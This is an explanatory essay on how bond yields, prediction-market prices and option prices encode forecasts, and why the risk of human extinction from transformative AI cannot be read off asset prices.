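# Asset prices and interest rates as forecasts of transformative AI and extinction

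## How does a price contain a forecast?

An asset's price today depends on what buyers and sellers expect to happen before its payments fall due. Economists and central banks have long inferred these expectations from prices, and some now do so for artificial intelligence. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond prices for signs that investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that causes large, lasting changes in living standards through very fast growth or catastrophe.

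The method has a particular problem with extinction, the worst such catastrophe. A forecast gets into a price because someone stands to gain by trading on it, and nobody can collect a gain after extinction. How much this weakens the method depends on how forecasts get into prices, which is easiest to see with a bond.

### A bond and its yield

A zero-coupon bond is a promise of one payment on one future date, with no interest before it. Suppose such a bond pays $100 in ten years and costs $61.10 today. Its yield is the annual return the buyer earns by holding it to the end, which is the rate at which $61.10 grows into $100 over ten years:

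yield = (100 / 61.10)^(1/10) − 1 = 5.05% a year

A bond's price and yield each determine the other, and they move in opposite directions. If the price drops to $55.58, a new buyer still gets $100 and earns 6.05%. This one-percentage-point rise in yield corresponds to a fall of about 9% in the price. On a thirty-year bond, the same rise would lower the price by about a quarter, because the higher rate compounds for three times as long.

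This has happened to US government bonds, known as Treasuries. In August 2020 the government sold a thirty-year bond at a yield of 1.406%. By July 2026, with thirty-year yields at 5.06%, that bond traded at around 48 cents on the dollar (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*). Its promised payments had not changed, but buyers wanted a higher return for waiting.

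### Real and nominal rates

The 5.05% above is a nominal rate, which means it is counted in dollars. If prices rise over the next ten years, a hundred dollars will buy less then than it does now. A real interest rate is the nominal rate minus expected inflation, and it is the rate that matters to someone choosing between consuming now and consuming later.

One kind of bond makes it possible to estimate expected inflation, which nobody can look up directly. The U.S. Treasury's guide, *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, explains how these bonds work. The amount the government owes on a TIPS rises and falls with the Consumer Price Index, and twice a year the government pays interest at a fixed rate on that adjusted amount. The holder earns the yield on top of inflation, whatever inflation turns out to be, so the yield is a real interest rate.

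On 19 November 2026 the Treasury auctioned ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at any such auction since July 2002. Ordinary ten-year Treasuries yielded 5.05% at the time. The German market report *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) puts the gap between them, known as break-even inflation, at 2.15%. If consumer prices rise by an average of 2.15% a year, the two bonds return the same, and if prices rise faster, TIPS return more. This gap is a first example of a forecast in a price. US prices had risen by 3.8% in the year to October (on a slightly different index), yet investors were still buying ordinary bonds, which would return more than TIPS only if inflation fell well below that rate and stayed low.

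The two parts of a nominal yield, the real yield and break-even inflation, can move separately. Enna (2026), in *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.169% to soft demand*, recorded a nominal yield of 4.60% and break-even inflation of 2.43% at an auction in May 2026. Between May and November the nominal yield rose by 0.45 points and the real yield by 0.73, because break-even inflation fell. Using the nominal yield alone would have missed more than a third of the rise in the real yield.

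Real yields also reflect things other than forecasts. TIPS make up 6.8% of the Treasury debt that investors can trade, and according to Richter, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, bought so many during the pandemic that it pushed the thirty-year real yield down to −0.6% by the end of 2021. News about monetary policy also moves these yields a lot. In November 2026 the ten-year real yield rose by a quarter of a percentage point in four trading days, which *US-Anleihen* (2026), another German market report, attributes to traders expecting a tougher Federal Reserve. Movements of this size make any effect of beliefs about AI harder to detect.

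### A dollar in a boom and a dollar in a slump

Unlike the bonds discussed so far, most assets are not certain to pay, so their prices depend on both when the money arrives and what the world is like at that time.

In a simple example, next year brings either a boom or a slump, each with a probability of 50%. In the slump people have lost jobs and savings, so an extra dollar goes on rent, while in the boom it goes on a slightly better holiday. In *Financial Markets and the Real Economy*, the economist John Cochrane describes this difference as one of hunger, meaning how much happier a person would be to find a dollar on the street. Investors will pay more today for a dollar they receive in the slump, when they are hungrier, than for one they receive in the boom.

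The stochastic discount factor measures this. It is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state, divided by that state's probability. Suppose it is 0.76 in the boom and 1.14 in the slump, and that a dollar buys the same amount in both. A contract that pays $1 only in the boom then costs 0.5 × 0.76 = $0.38, and one that pays $1 only in the slump costs 0.5 × 1.14 = $0.57. Someone who buys both gets a dollar whatever happens, so a riskless one-year bond paying $1 must cost $0.95, a yield of about 5.3%.

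These numbers have a source in people's choices. Cochrane (2001), in *Asset Pricing*, derives them from an investor who is deciding whether to buy a little more of some asset. Buying costs her the price p, and so some consumption today. In return she gets a payoff x next year, which she values according to how much an extra unit of consumption will then be worth to her (its marginal utility, written u′) and shades down a little for impatience (a factor β, just under 1). She goes on buying until the loss today equals the expected gain. Rearranging that condition gives

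p = E(m·x), where m = β·u′(consumption next year) / u′(consumption today)

E is the average over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and m is the stochastic discount factor. In a common version of the model, marginal utility is inversely proportional to the square of consumption. If β is 0.97, the example's values for m of 0.76 and 1.14 mean that consumption grows by 13% in the boom and shrinks by about 8% in the slump. Real economies seldom swing this much in a year, but large swings make the arithmetic easier to see.

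The same equation gives the price of any claim. The price is the sum, across all states, of the claim's payoff in each state times that state's probability and discount factor. The three claims below have the same average payoff but very different prices.

| Claim | Pays in boom | Pays in slump | Average payoff | Price today | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | $140 | $60 | $100 | $87.40 | 14.4% |
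| Riskless bond | $100 | $100 | $100 | $95.00 | 5.3% |
| Insurance | $60 | $140 | $100 | $102.60 | −2.5% |

The share is cheap because it pays badly in a slump, when money is scarce. The insurance pays out in a slump, so people buy it even though it costs more than it pays out on average, as they do with fire insurance. The share and the insurance are equally volatile, so volatility cannot explain the difference in price.

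An outsider could use these prices to estimate the probability of the slump by dividing the price of a dollar paid in the slump, $0.57, by the price of a certain dollar, $0.95. The result, 60%, is the slump's risk-neutral probability, which is the probability the price would imply if investors valued a dollar equally in every state. The true probability is 50%. In general, a state's risk-neutral probability is its true probability multiplied by its discount factor and divided by the average discount factor, here 0.5 × 1.14 / 0.95. Risk-neutral probabilities therefore make bad states look more likely than they are and good states, such as the boom at 40%, look less likely.

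The outsider cannot get back from 60% to 50% using prices alone. *Notes on Disasters and Asset Returns* (Backus, Chernov and Martin, 2008) makes this point about share options, contracts whose value depends on how far a share price moves. Even a whole set of option prices reveals only the risk-neutral distribution, and estimating the true one also requires historical evidence. Such evidence is hard to get for an event that has never happened.

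She might try to calculate the discount factor from data on consumption. Cochrane did so for ten portfolios of New York shares, sorted by company size. In the example above, marginal utility falls with the second power of consumption. He needed the 241st power to best fit the actual returns, which would imply an almost unbelievable dislike of risk, and even then the errors were about as large as the differences in return that he was trying to explain. The equation p = E(m·x) is better supported than claims about what determines the discount factor. As Andrews and Farboodi note, some discount factor fits all traded prices as long as the market offers no arbitrage, meaning no chance of a gain without paying anything or risking a loss.

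This is also why Andrews and Farboodi study bonds. A share price can rise because investors expect higher profits, or because they have changed their minds about what future money is worth to them. A riskless bond has a fixed payoff, which leaves only the second explanation. Its price is the average discount factor over the life of the bond, and for a bond lasting h years

yield = (average discount factor)^(−1/h) − 1

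If the TIPS of November 2026 were zero-coupon bonds, their real yield of 2.903% would mean an average ten-year discount factor of about 0.75. Investors would be giving up about 75 cents' worth of consumption in 2026 for a dollar's worth in 2036.

### Why anyone corrects a wrong price

The usual reason for trusting the beliefs in a price is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the information available to traders. The economist Eugene Fama put it into its standard form in 1970. The argument for it rests on traders' desire for profit, not on the wisdom of crowds. Traders who notice a mispriced forecast can profit by trading on it, and their trades reduce the mispricing.

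The contract described earlier pays $1 in the slump and costs 57 cents. Suppose a trader finds good evidence that the chance of a slump is 70%. The contract is then worth 0.7 × 1.14, or about 80 cents, to her, so she buys, and her buying drives the price up. The price comes to reflect her evidence even though she isn't trying to inform anybody, and this happens faster if rivals have found the same evidence.

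Her buying has a limit. The more of these contracts she owns, the richer she will be in a slump, and the less one more slump dollar is worth to her. In Cochrane's account she stops when her own valuation has come down to the market price, which may be well short of 80 cents. (Whether the purchases of many such traders add up to their average belief is a separate problem.)

The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because calling a price wrong requires a view of the right discount factor. Cochrane observes that when prices don't fit a model, one can conclude either that the model needs work or that the asset is mispriced and a shrewd investor can profit. Someone who thinks real interest rates are too low given the AI she expects faces the same choice. Other traders may have missed something, in which case she should bet against them, or her theory of interest rates may be wrong.

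To make the bet, traders need something to trade. They can't trade a slump directly, so they use bonds and shares that a slump would affect. A trader who thinks an asset is overpriced must also be able to sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Cochrane points out that where short selling is restricted or trading is costly, the pricing equation becomes a set of inequalities, and a price can then be somewhat wrong without anyone being able to profit by correcting it.

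The trader also needs enough capital to wait until the bet makes money. An investor who bet in 2015 that thirty-year Treasury yields would rise was eventually right, but yields did not reach their low, about 1%, until March 2020. By then she had large losses, and a lender or an impatient client could have forced her to close the position before yields rose.

Then someone has to honour the contract. A Treasury bond depends on the government that issued it, TIPS need an office that still compiles the price index, and a private bet needs a loser who can pay. Last, the trader has to be alive to spend the gain. This condition is so obvious that finance textbooks rarely state it, but the equation assumes it by including next year's marginal utility, which requires someone to be alive next year.

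Extinction removes this last condition, and it also rules out payment, since no debtor or creditor is left. The other two conditions hold until then. Bonds still trade and funds still have money, so an investor who is sure of extinction can place her bet today, but she will have no use for the winnings afterwards. The discount factor on a contract that pays out only if humanity dies is zero, so the contract is worth nothing to her whether she puts the chance of extinction at 1% or at 90%.

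If growth is very fast, the trader survives to collect. Payment may be less certain, because a change large enough to multiply incomes could also upset the companies, tax systems and currencies on which today's contracts depend. But the main effect is that a richer trader values the gain less. Suppose there is a 50% chance that consumption rises tenfold and a 50% chance that it stays the same. Ignore impatience, and assume as before that marginal utility falls with the square of consumption. An extra dollar in the rich world is then worth a hundredth as much as a dollar today. A contract that pays $1 only in that world costs half a cent, and an outsider who divides this by the price of a riskless bond (50.5 cents) will estimate the chance of the boom at about 1%.

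## When does a price equal a probability?

A dollar paid only in a tenfold boom is cheap because the boom would make its owner rich anyway. Most events don't affect traders' wealth like this. Traders are about as well off whichever candidate wins a Senate seat, so a dollar is worth the same to them either way. The discount factor is then equal in both states and doesn't distort the price.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. Newspapers routinely report a price of 10 cents on a $1 contract as a 10% chance. But traders disagree about the chance, which is partly why they trade, and the single price that results from their different beliefs depends on how much each of them is willing to bet.

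### From many beliefs to one price

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out what can be inferred from a price in a simple case. Each trader has a fixed budget, unrelated to her belief, and is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her expected winnings. So if a "yes" contract costs π and she thinks the event's probability is higher than π, she spends her whole budget on "yes" contracts. If she thinks the probability is lower, she spends it all on "no" contracts, which cost 1 − π and pay $1 if the event doesn't happen.

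Every yes contract needs a no contract on the other side, so the two camps must end up with equal numbers. Let s be the share of traders whose beliefs are above the price, and give each trader $1. The yes camp buys s/π contracts and the no camp buys (1 − s)/(1 − π). These are equal only if

s = π

A price of 10 cents therefore means that 10% of traders put the chance above 10%, not that traders on average put it at 10%.

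This leaves plenty of room for the average. It is highest if the 10% are certain that the event will happen and everyone else puts the chance just below 10%, which gives 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. It is lowest if the 10% put the chance just above 10% and everyone else puts it at zero, which gives 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Replacing 0.10 by π in the same two sums gives Manski's general result:

π² < mean belief < 2π − π²

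The price is the midpoint of this interval, whose width is 2π(1 − π). Because the width shrinks towards either end of the scale, Manski concludes that prices near 0 or 1 are the most informative about the average belief, which is true if errors are measured in percentage points. For an unlikely catastrophe, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower often matters more, and by that measure low prices are the least informative. The upper bound is 3 times the lower at a price of 50 cents, 19 times at 10 cents, and 199 times at 1 cent.

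Learning from the price need not narrow the interval either. If traders see a price of 10 cents and move their estimates part of the way towards it, each trader's estimate stays on the same side of the price, so her bet doesn't change. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*, find that when risk-neutral traders start from different beliefs and can invest only a limited amount, the price moves by less than new information warrants.

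### How much people bet

Manski suggested that his assumptions might be a best case for reading prices as probabilities. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that they are the worst case. Few people would stake everything they have, as he assumes, on a contract that costs 10 cents because they think it is worth 11. People who dislike risk bet more the further the price is from their own estimate, which brings the price much closer to the average belief.

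Their main example is logarithmic utility, under which an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. A trader with wealth y and belief q chooses the number of yes contracts, x, that maximises

q·log(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q)·log(y − xπ)

The first term covers the case where she wins 1 − π on each contract, and the second the case where she loses π. The solution is

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

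where a negative x means that she bets against the event. Her bet is proportional to her wealth and to the gap between her belief and the price. Across all traders the bets must add up to zero, and they do so only when π equals the average of all the beliefs, each weighted by its holder's wealth. The weighting may even help, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz note, if people with a record of good forecasts have grown richer.

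Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, proved the same result for traders whose wealth is unrelated to their beliefs. According to He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs*, when traders share a utility function, the price equals their mean belief if and only if that function is logarithmic. In practice, then, it matters how far the price is from the mean belief when traders are somewhat more or less risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies.

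The price usually stays close to the mean belief. Gjerstad used a published range of risk-aversion estimates, all slightly below the logarithmic level, and five roughly bell-shaped distributions of beliefs with means between 30% and 70%. The price was within 0.8 cents of the mean in every case. Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs evenly over a range of ten percentage points and typically found gaps of less than one point, except with risk-neutral traders. When they doubled the range, the gaps grew but stayed small for ordinary levels of risk aversion.

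The approximation is worst when the price is close to $0 or $1 and beliefs vary widely. If ninety of a hundred equally wealthy traders put the chance of an event at 1% and the other ten put it at 50%, their average belief is 5.9%. The table gives the price for different degrees of risk aversion. Economists measure risk aversion by the power of wealth to which marginal utility is inversely proportional. This power is 0 for a risk-neutral trader and 1 for a trader with logarithmic utility.

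| Risk aversion (power) | Price of the yes contract |
|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 10.0 cents |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 5.9 cents |
| 2 | 3.1 cents |
| 5 | 2.0 cents |

The price falls by four-fifths across the rows even though nobody's belief changes. Risk-neutral believers bet all their money on a contract they think is worth five times its price. Cautious believers bet only a modest amount, so the sceptics, who are far more numerous, pull the price towards their own estimate of 1%. Beliefs about an unlikely disaster would be distributed roughly like this if a minority considered it quite likely.

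To judge which row is realistic, we can use cases where Wolfers and Zitzewitz observed beliefs and prices together. One was a contest in which an average of 1,320 players per game stated the probability that a team would win an American football match, under a scoring rule that rewarded honest answers. Prices on a real-money exchange were close to the players' average, and where they differed they were further from 50 cents, which fits a power of about 5. Another was a survey asking Americans for the chance that a share fund would gain at least 10% in a year. Answers averaged 31% and varied enormously, and a power of 1 or 2 fitted best. Both measurements are imprecise, because the players and survey respondents were not the people trading, but they are evidence against Manski's assumption that traders are risk-neutral.

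The question so far has been whether a price matches what traders believe, but most users of prediction markets want to know whether it predicts events. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) calls Manski's paper something of a red herring because proponents claim that prices predict events well, whatever the average trader thinks. For elections and football matches, one can check that claim by counting how often 10-cent contracts pay out. An event without precedent has no such record, so the case for reading its price as a probability depends more on the link between beliefs and prices.

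### A whole distribution from options

A prediction contract gives one number about one event, while options on a share index can give a probability for every level the index might reach. A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price, the strike, on a given date. An index call with a strike of 100 pays $10 if the index ends at 110 and nothing if it ends at 100 or below.

*Prices of State-Contingent Claims Implicit in Option Prices* (Breeden and Litzenberger, 1978) showed how to combine calls into a bet on a single outcome. Suppose that one-year calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 cost $15.50, $8.60 and $4.10 and, for simplicity, that the index can end only at multiples of ten. An investor buys one call at 90, sells two at 100 and buys one at 110.

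| Index ends at | Call at 90 | Two calls sold at 100 | Call at 110 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or below | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 100 | $10 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| 110 | $20 | −$20 | $0 | $0 |
| 120 | $30 | −$40 | $10 | $0 |

The package pays $10 if the index ends at exactly 100, and otherwise nothing. It costs 15.50 − 2 × 8.60 + 4.10 = $2.40, so a dollar paid only in that state costs 24 cents. If a certain dollar next year costs 95 cents, the probability of ending at 100 comes out at 0.24/0.95, or about 25%. Repeating this at every strike gives the whole distribution. With strikes packed ever more closely together, the sum becomes a second derivative:

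density at K = (1/B) × d²C/dK²

Here C is the price of a call with strike K, and B is the price of a dollar paid with certainty. Options trade only at some strikes within a limited range, so analysts must estimate the rest with a fitted curve. Wolfers and Zitzewitz had to do this for the 10% gain in their survey because there was usually no option on exactly that event.

The 25% is a risk-neutral probability, because a fall in the share index, unlike the result of a typical Senate race, makes most investors poorer at once. When option prices seem to show a 5% chance of a crash, investors may believe the chance is 2% but strongly want insurance.

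### Can the true probabilities be recovered?

In *The Recovery Theorem*, Ross (2015) claimed that under certain conditions prices alone are enough to separate investors' beliefs from their wish for insurance, which most economists had assumed was impossible.

He assumed that the economy moves among a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. He also assumed that the discount factor between two states depends only on impatience, δ, and on how hungry people are in each. Take two states, and let k be the value of an extra dollar in a slump relative to a boom. Then

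price in a boom of a dollar paid in a slump = δ × k × P(boom to slump)

price in a slump of a dollar paid in a boom = δ × (1/k) × P(slump to boom)

Multiplying the price of a slump dollar in a boom by the price of a boom dollar in a slump cancels k, because k raises the first price by the same factor as it lowers the second. Adding the prices for staying in a boom and staying in a slump gives four equations for four unknowns (δ, k and the two chances of switching), so the prices determine the probabilities. Suppose that in a boom a boom dollar costs 76.8 cents and a slump dollar 23.04 cents, while in a slump they cost 16 and 76.8 cents. The only solution is δ = 0.96, k = 1.2 and a 20% chance of switching each year from either state. The risk-neutral chance of a slump, starting from a boom, would have been 23%.

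With more states, there are still as many equations as unknowns, and a theorem about matrices with positive entries guarantees a single solution. Nobody can observe during a boom the prices that would hold in a slump, but Ross infers them from options with different expiry dates by assuming that the probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time.

*Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2016) objects to the assumption about the discount factor. The assumption requires that when the economy returns to a boom, people value extra consumption exactly as much as they did in the last one. If shocks have permanent effects, this is false, and the method gives the wrong probabilities with no sign of the error.

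Ross's procedure can go badly wrong, as the earlier boom-and-slump example shows. Suppose that the same boom and slump are equally likely every year, and that each year starts from wherever the last one ended. A dollar paid in a slump then always costs 57 cents and a dollar paid in a boom 38 cents, whatever happened the year before. Ross's equations have only one solution for these prices. It has k = 1, as if a dollar were worth the same in both states, and it puts the chance of a slump at 60%, which is the risk-neutral probability, instead of the true 50%.

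Borovička and colleagues show that, in general, Ross's recovery theorem yields a probability that still includes the market's price for permanent risks. There is good reason to think these risks matter, because standard models with lasting shocks to consumption growth imply that they do, as do the low returns on long-term bonds compared with shares. The objection is close to decisive for transformative AI, since a large and lasting change in living standards is by definition a permanent shock.

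### Money tied up for years

Even if a dollar is worth the same in every outcome, a prediction contract that settles far in the future can give a poor forecast. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who sees a contract at 50 cents and believes the true probability is 60%. She expects to make 10 cents on each contract. That is an excellent bet if the contract settles tomorrow, but over five years it amounts to 3.7% a year, with a large chance of losing everything. A safe bond may pay more, so she doesn't make the trade that would help correct the price.

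Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, added this cost to Manski's model. Let b be the amount a trader requires at settlement for each dollar she gives up now. She buys yes at price p only if her belief q is above pb, and buys no only if 1 − q is above (1 − p)b. For example, b might be 1.10 for a trader who wants a 10% annual return and has to wait a year for settlement. At a price of 10 cents, she buys yes only if she believes the probability is above 11%, and no only if she believes it is below 1%. If she is confident that the probability is 2%, she thinks the price is five times too high, but she stays out because buying no would tie up 90 cents for a year to gain at most 10.

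The cost falls mainly on whoever takes the expensive side, which for a long shot is the person betting against it. Under fairly general conditions on traders' beliefs, this pushes prices towards 50 cents and makes unlikely events look more likely than traders think they are.

Suppose in this model that traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest. For a contract settling in ten years, b is 1.63. Even a trader certain that the event will happen won't pay more than 61 cents, and one certain that it won't happen will bet against it only if the yes price is above 39 cents. If the contract takes more than a little over fourteen years to settle, b exceeds 2, and there is no price that both a buyer and a seller would accept.

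Page and Clemen tested the model on Intrade, an online exchange, using 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets on politics, sport and other events, all lasting about a month or more. To stop a few popular events from dominating, they grouped linked markets (all those on one election, for instance) and drew ten transactions at random from each group. They then compared prices with how often the events happened.

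| Price | Frequency, all markets | Frequency, political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

Prices were fairly accurate close to settlement and more distorted when over a hundred days remained. Page and Clemen also checked whether anyone could have profited. In the later half of the markets, buying every contract above 50 cents and selling every one below it returned 9.55% on average, but a trader who discounted the future at 25% a year would have gained nothing. The delay before settlement may explain the distortion, but so may the fact that traders know less about distant events. The model also rules out trade at very high and very low prices in long-dated markets, yet some people traded at those prices. Page and Clemen suggest that they enjoyed gambling or wanted to use the price to send a message.

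Newer exchanges show a similar pattern. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. It found that prices became more accurate as closing approached but still overstated the chances of long shots. *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported on a study of 2.24 million resolved markets, which also found that prices behave more like probabilities as events draw near.

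In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) tried to measure directly how much waiting for payment lowers prices on Polymarket, where traders use cryptocurrency. They treat a price as a probability multiplied by a discount for the delay until payment. Their example is a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months the no side traded at around 96 cents, so anyone who locked up money for most of a year could gain 4.2%. Since a yes and a no together are worth $1, the yes side cost about 4 cents. That price is consistent with traders thinking the Second Coming practically impossible, so it would be a mistake to read it as a 4% chance.

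To estimate the discount, Gebele and Matthes selected contracts in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven straight days and had no large reversal later. They treated the highest prices at each time to settlement as the value of a nearly certain dollar. Correcting for the resulting discounts removed between 48% and 88% of the tendency for near-certain contracts to look cheaper the longer they had to run. Some of what they count as discount may be remaining doubt about the outcome, which would make the estimated discount too large.

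Exchanges can reduce this cost by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025 with 4% a year on selected long-dated markets. Intrade had paid interest too, but only on balances above $20,000, and Page and Clemen still found the bias there. Maresca wrote in February 2026 that the newer schemes were too recent to judge from real long-dated markets, so he simulated them with language models as traders. Each simulated market lasted either four days or two years and was run with or without interest, and the traders received the same information in every version.

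Without interest, traders put 17% of their wealth into the two-year markets, compared with 75% in the four-day ones. Interest raised the two-year share to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. Even without interest, the longer wait added a bias of only 0.72 percentage points, whereas Page and Clemen's data had suggested between 4.7 and 10.9. The traders were language models, which may trade more rationally than people do, so the bias in real markets could be larger. The interest on offer is close to that of a savings account, which is little compensation for someone who would otherwise hold shares. Maresca's longest market ran for only two years.

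## What happens to a price when the event ends the payoff?

A long wait for payment makes a prediction contract less attractive, but a bet on human extinction is worth nothing because nobody would be left to collect. The risk of extinction also lowers the prices of ordinary financial claims that aren't bets on it.

### Betting on extinction and betting on survival

Suppose all investors think there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and expect life to go on as usual otherwise. Without this risk, an inflation-adjusted dollar due in ten years would cost 75 cents. One contract pays $1 in ten years if humanity has died out, and another pays $1 if it has survived.

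Each price is again a sum over outcomes of probability times discount factor times payoff. The discount factor is 0.75 if humanity survives and zero if it doesn't, because no one would be left to consume what a dollar buys.

extinction contract: 0.10 × 0 × $1 + 0.90 × 0.75 × $0 = $0

survival contract: 0.10 × 0 × $0 + 0.90 × 0.75 × $1 = $0.675

If the chance of extinction were 90%, the extinction contract would still be worth nothing, and the survival contract would be worth 7.5 cents.

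Bargaining would lead to the same price of zero. Buyers have no reason to offer even a cent for the extinction contract. Sellers would accept a cent, since they will never have to pay out, and they would undercut each other until the price reached zero.

An ordinary inflation-protected bond promises $1 in ten years whatever happens. Its payment in the extinction state is worth nothing, so it costs 67.5 cents, the same as the survival contract. Because every bond is in effect a survival contract, an outsider can't find a probability as in the boom-and-slump example, by dividing the price of a contract by the price of a riskless bond. She would get 67.5/67.5, or 100%, for the survival contract and 0% for the extinction contract whatever investors believed, as long as they gave survival some chance.

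The risk lowers the bond's price from 75 cents to 67.5 and raises its yield by about 1.1 percentage points a year. But nobody can observe what the price would be without the risk, so the outsider can't tell how much of the yield comes from it.

Finance theory usually rules out a discount factor of zero in any possible state, because a claim on a dollar in that state would then be free, an arbitrage that investors would exploit without limit. Andrews and Farboodi point out that this reasoning fails for extinction if investors place no value on payments made after everyone is dead. They therefore require only that the discount factor never be negative, rather than that it always be positive.

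### Catastrophes with survivors

Most catastrophes leave people alive who badly need money. To compare them with extinction, let p now stand for an event's probability instead of a price. Leaving out ordinary discounting for time, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs

price ≈ p × s × m

Here s is the chance that the holder survives and the contract is honoured, and m is the value of a dollar after the event relative to its value if the event doesn't happen. For three events, each with a probability of 10%, the prices might look like this:

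| Event | s | m | Price of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 1 | 1.5 | 15 cents |
| Collapse | 0.3 | 5 | 15 cents |
| Extinction | 0 | none | 0 cents |

If marginal utility falls with the square of consumption, as in earlier examples, an m of 1.5 means that consumption drops by about 18%, and an m of 5 means that it drops by about 55%. Output per person has fallen by similar amounts in the past. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) found 60 falls of at least 15% across 35 countries, not counting declines that followed demobilisation after wars. Output per person fell by 20% in Australia in the Great Depression, and by 52% in Japan and 58% in Austria towards the end of the Second World War.

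His data also give some idea of s. In the eight countries with figures for the Great Depression, short-term government debt returned an average of 7.5% a year after inflation, so it protected people who held it as insurance against a slump. But in the five countries with data for the Second World War, the same kind of debt lost an average of 18% a year after inflation. Governments seldom refused to pay outright during the world wars, but inflation destroyed much of the value of what they owed.

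Barro concluded that lenders suffered a partial default in 25 of the 60 episodes. In his model he therefore sets the chance of default in a disaster at 40%, and assumes that in a default lenders lose the same fraction of their money as the economy loses of its output, so after a 55% collapse they recover an average of 78% of what they are owed. If partial payment is treated as a lower s, the contract in the table would cost 0.10 × 0.78 × 5 = 39 cents, almost four times the event's probability. The 0.3 in the table describes a collapse that does much more damage to courts, banks and governments than a typical disaster in Barro's list.

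As a catastrophe gets worse, the price of insuring against it first rises and then falls. It rises from 15 cents for the slump to 39 cents for a collapse like those of the world wars, then falls back to 15 cents if most contracts fail and to zero at extinction. An outsider who sees a price of 15 cents therefore can't tell whether the contract covers a slump or a collapse in which most contracts fail. Even if she knows that it covers a collapse, she needs an estimate of s, and the only historical estimates come from disasters that institutions partly survived.

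The formula is approximate because s and m are related. A contract is most likely to pay in milder versions of a collapse, when people are less desperate. The correct m is the value of a dollar in the cases where the contract pays, which may be well below the average across all versions of the collapse.

### Why extinction isn't zero consumption

Extinction is poorly modeled as a collapse in which consumption falls by 100%, because m grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under the same assumption about marginal utility, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone left with a tenth of her usual consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone left with a hundredth. At zero consumption, a dollar would be infinitely valuable, and so would a contract that paid out only in extinction.

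The economist Andrew Chen had AI agents write all of *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) except the preface. The paper is about why investors might pay a high price for AI companies' shares, and its model sets consumption to zero after extinction. In the preface, Chen lists this among the agents' minor mathematical errors and says it is cleaner to treat consumption after extinction as undefined.

The error doesn't affect the agents' price formulas, which leave extinction out of the sum, but it does matter for the investor's wellbeing. With the preferences in the model, zero consumption gives her a utility of minus infinity. Any chance of extinction then makes her expected utility minus infinity too, so she can't rank one choice above another.

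Andrews and Farboodi avoid the problem by assigning each person a separate level of wellbeing after the date when assets stop mattering. This level can be anything that doesn't depend on what the person owned. An investor can then dread extinction and still regard a payment made after it as worthless.

### Why some disasters lower interest rates

A safe bond pays whether or not a disaster happens, so its price includes both cases. Before ordinary discounting, a bond that promises $1 costs

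(1 − p) × 1 + p × s × m = 1 + p × (s × m − 1)

The risk of an event raises the bond's price if s × m is above 1 and lowers it if s × m is below 1. In both the slump and the collapse in the table, s × m is 1.5, so a 10% risk of either raises the price from $1.00 to $1.05 and lowers the yield. In extinction, s × m is zero, so a 10% risk cuts the price to $0.90 and raises the yield.

Economists developed models of the first kind to explain why safe assets have paid so little compared with shares. In 1988 Rietz proposed that investors fear rare depressions, in which shares do badly but safe debt still pays. Barro tested the idea with his list of disasters, which implied that a country had a 1.7% chance each year of entering one. Including disasters in his model lowers the predicted return on short-term government debt from 12.7% a year after inflation to 3.5%, much closer to the 1.7% that such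 debt earned on average in seven large economies between 1954 and 2004.

The rate falls because people save more when they may soon be poor, and because they prefer to save in something that will still pay if they are. The size of the effect depends heavily on how much people dislike risk. Barro gets 3.5% by assuming that marginal utility falls with the fourth power of consumption. With the third power, his model predicts 6.1%. Andrews and Farboodi group a 2012 model by Xavier Gabaix with Barro's because its assets also keep paying when consumption is low.

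*Rare Events and the Equity Premium* (Barro 2005), an earlier version of Barro's paper, treats the end of the world separately and compares it with a disaster that halves output but leaves debts intact. Barro assumed that marginal utility falls with the third power of consumption, so a dollar is worth eight times as much after the disaster and s × m − 1 equals 7. Each percentage point added to the annual chance of such a disaster therefore lowers the safe interest rate by about seven points. For the end of the world, s × m − 1 equals −1, so each added percentage point raises the rate by one point.

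The two risks also affect shares differently. When people fear a collapse, they want bonds more than shares, and the gap between the expected returns on the two widens. When they fear the end of the world, they have no reason to switch, because both assets would be equally useless. They save less, as if they had become more impatient, and the expected returns on both must rise by the same amount for people to hold the existing supply.

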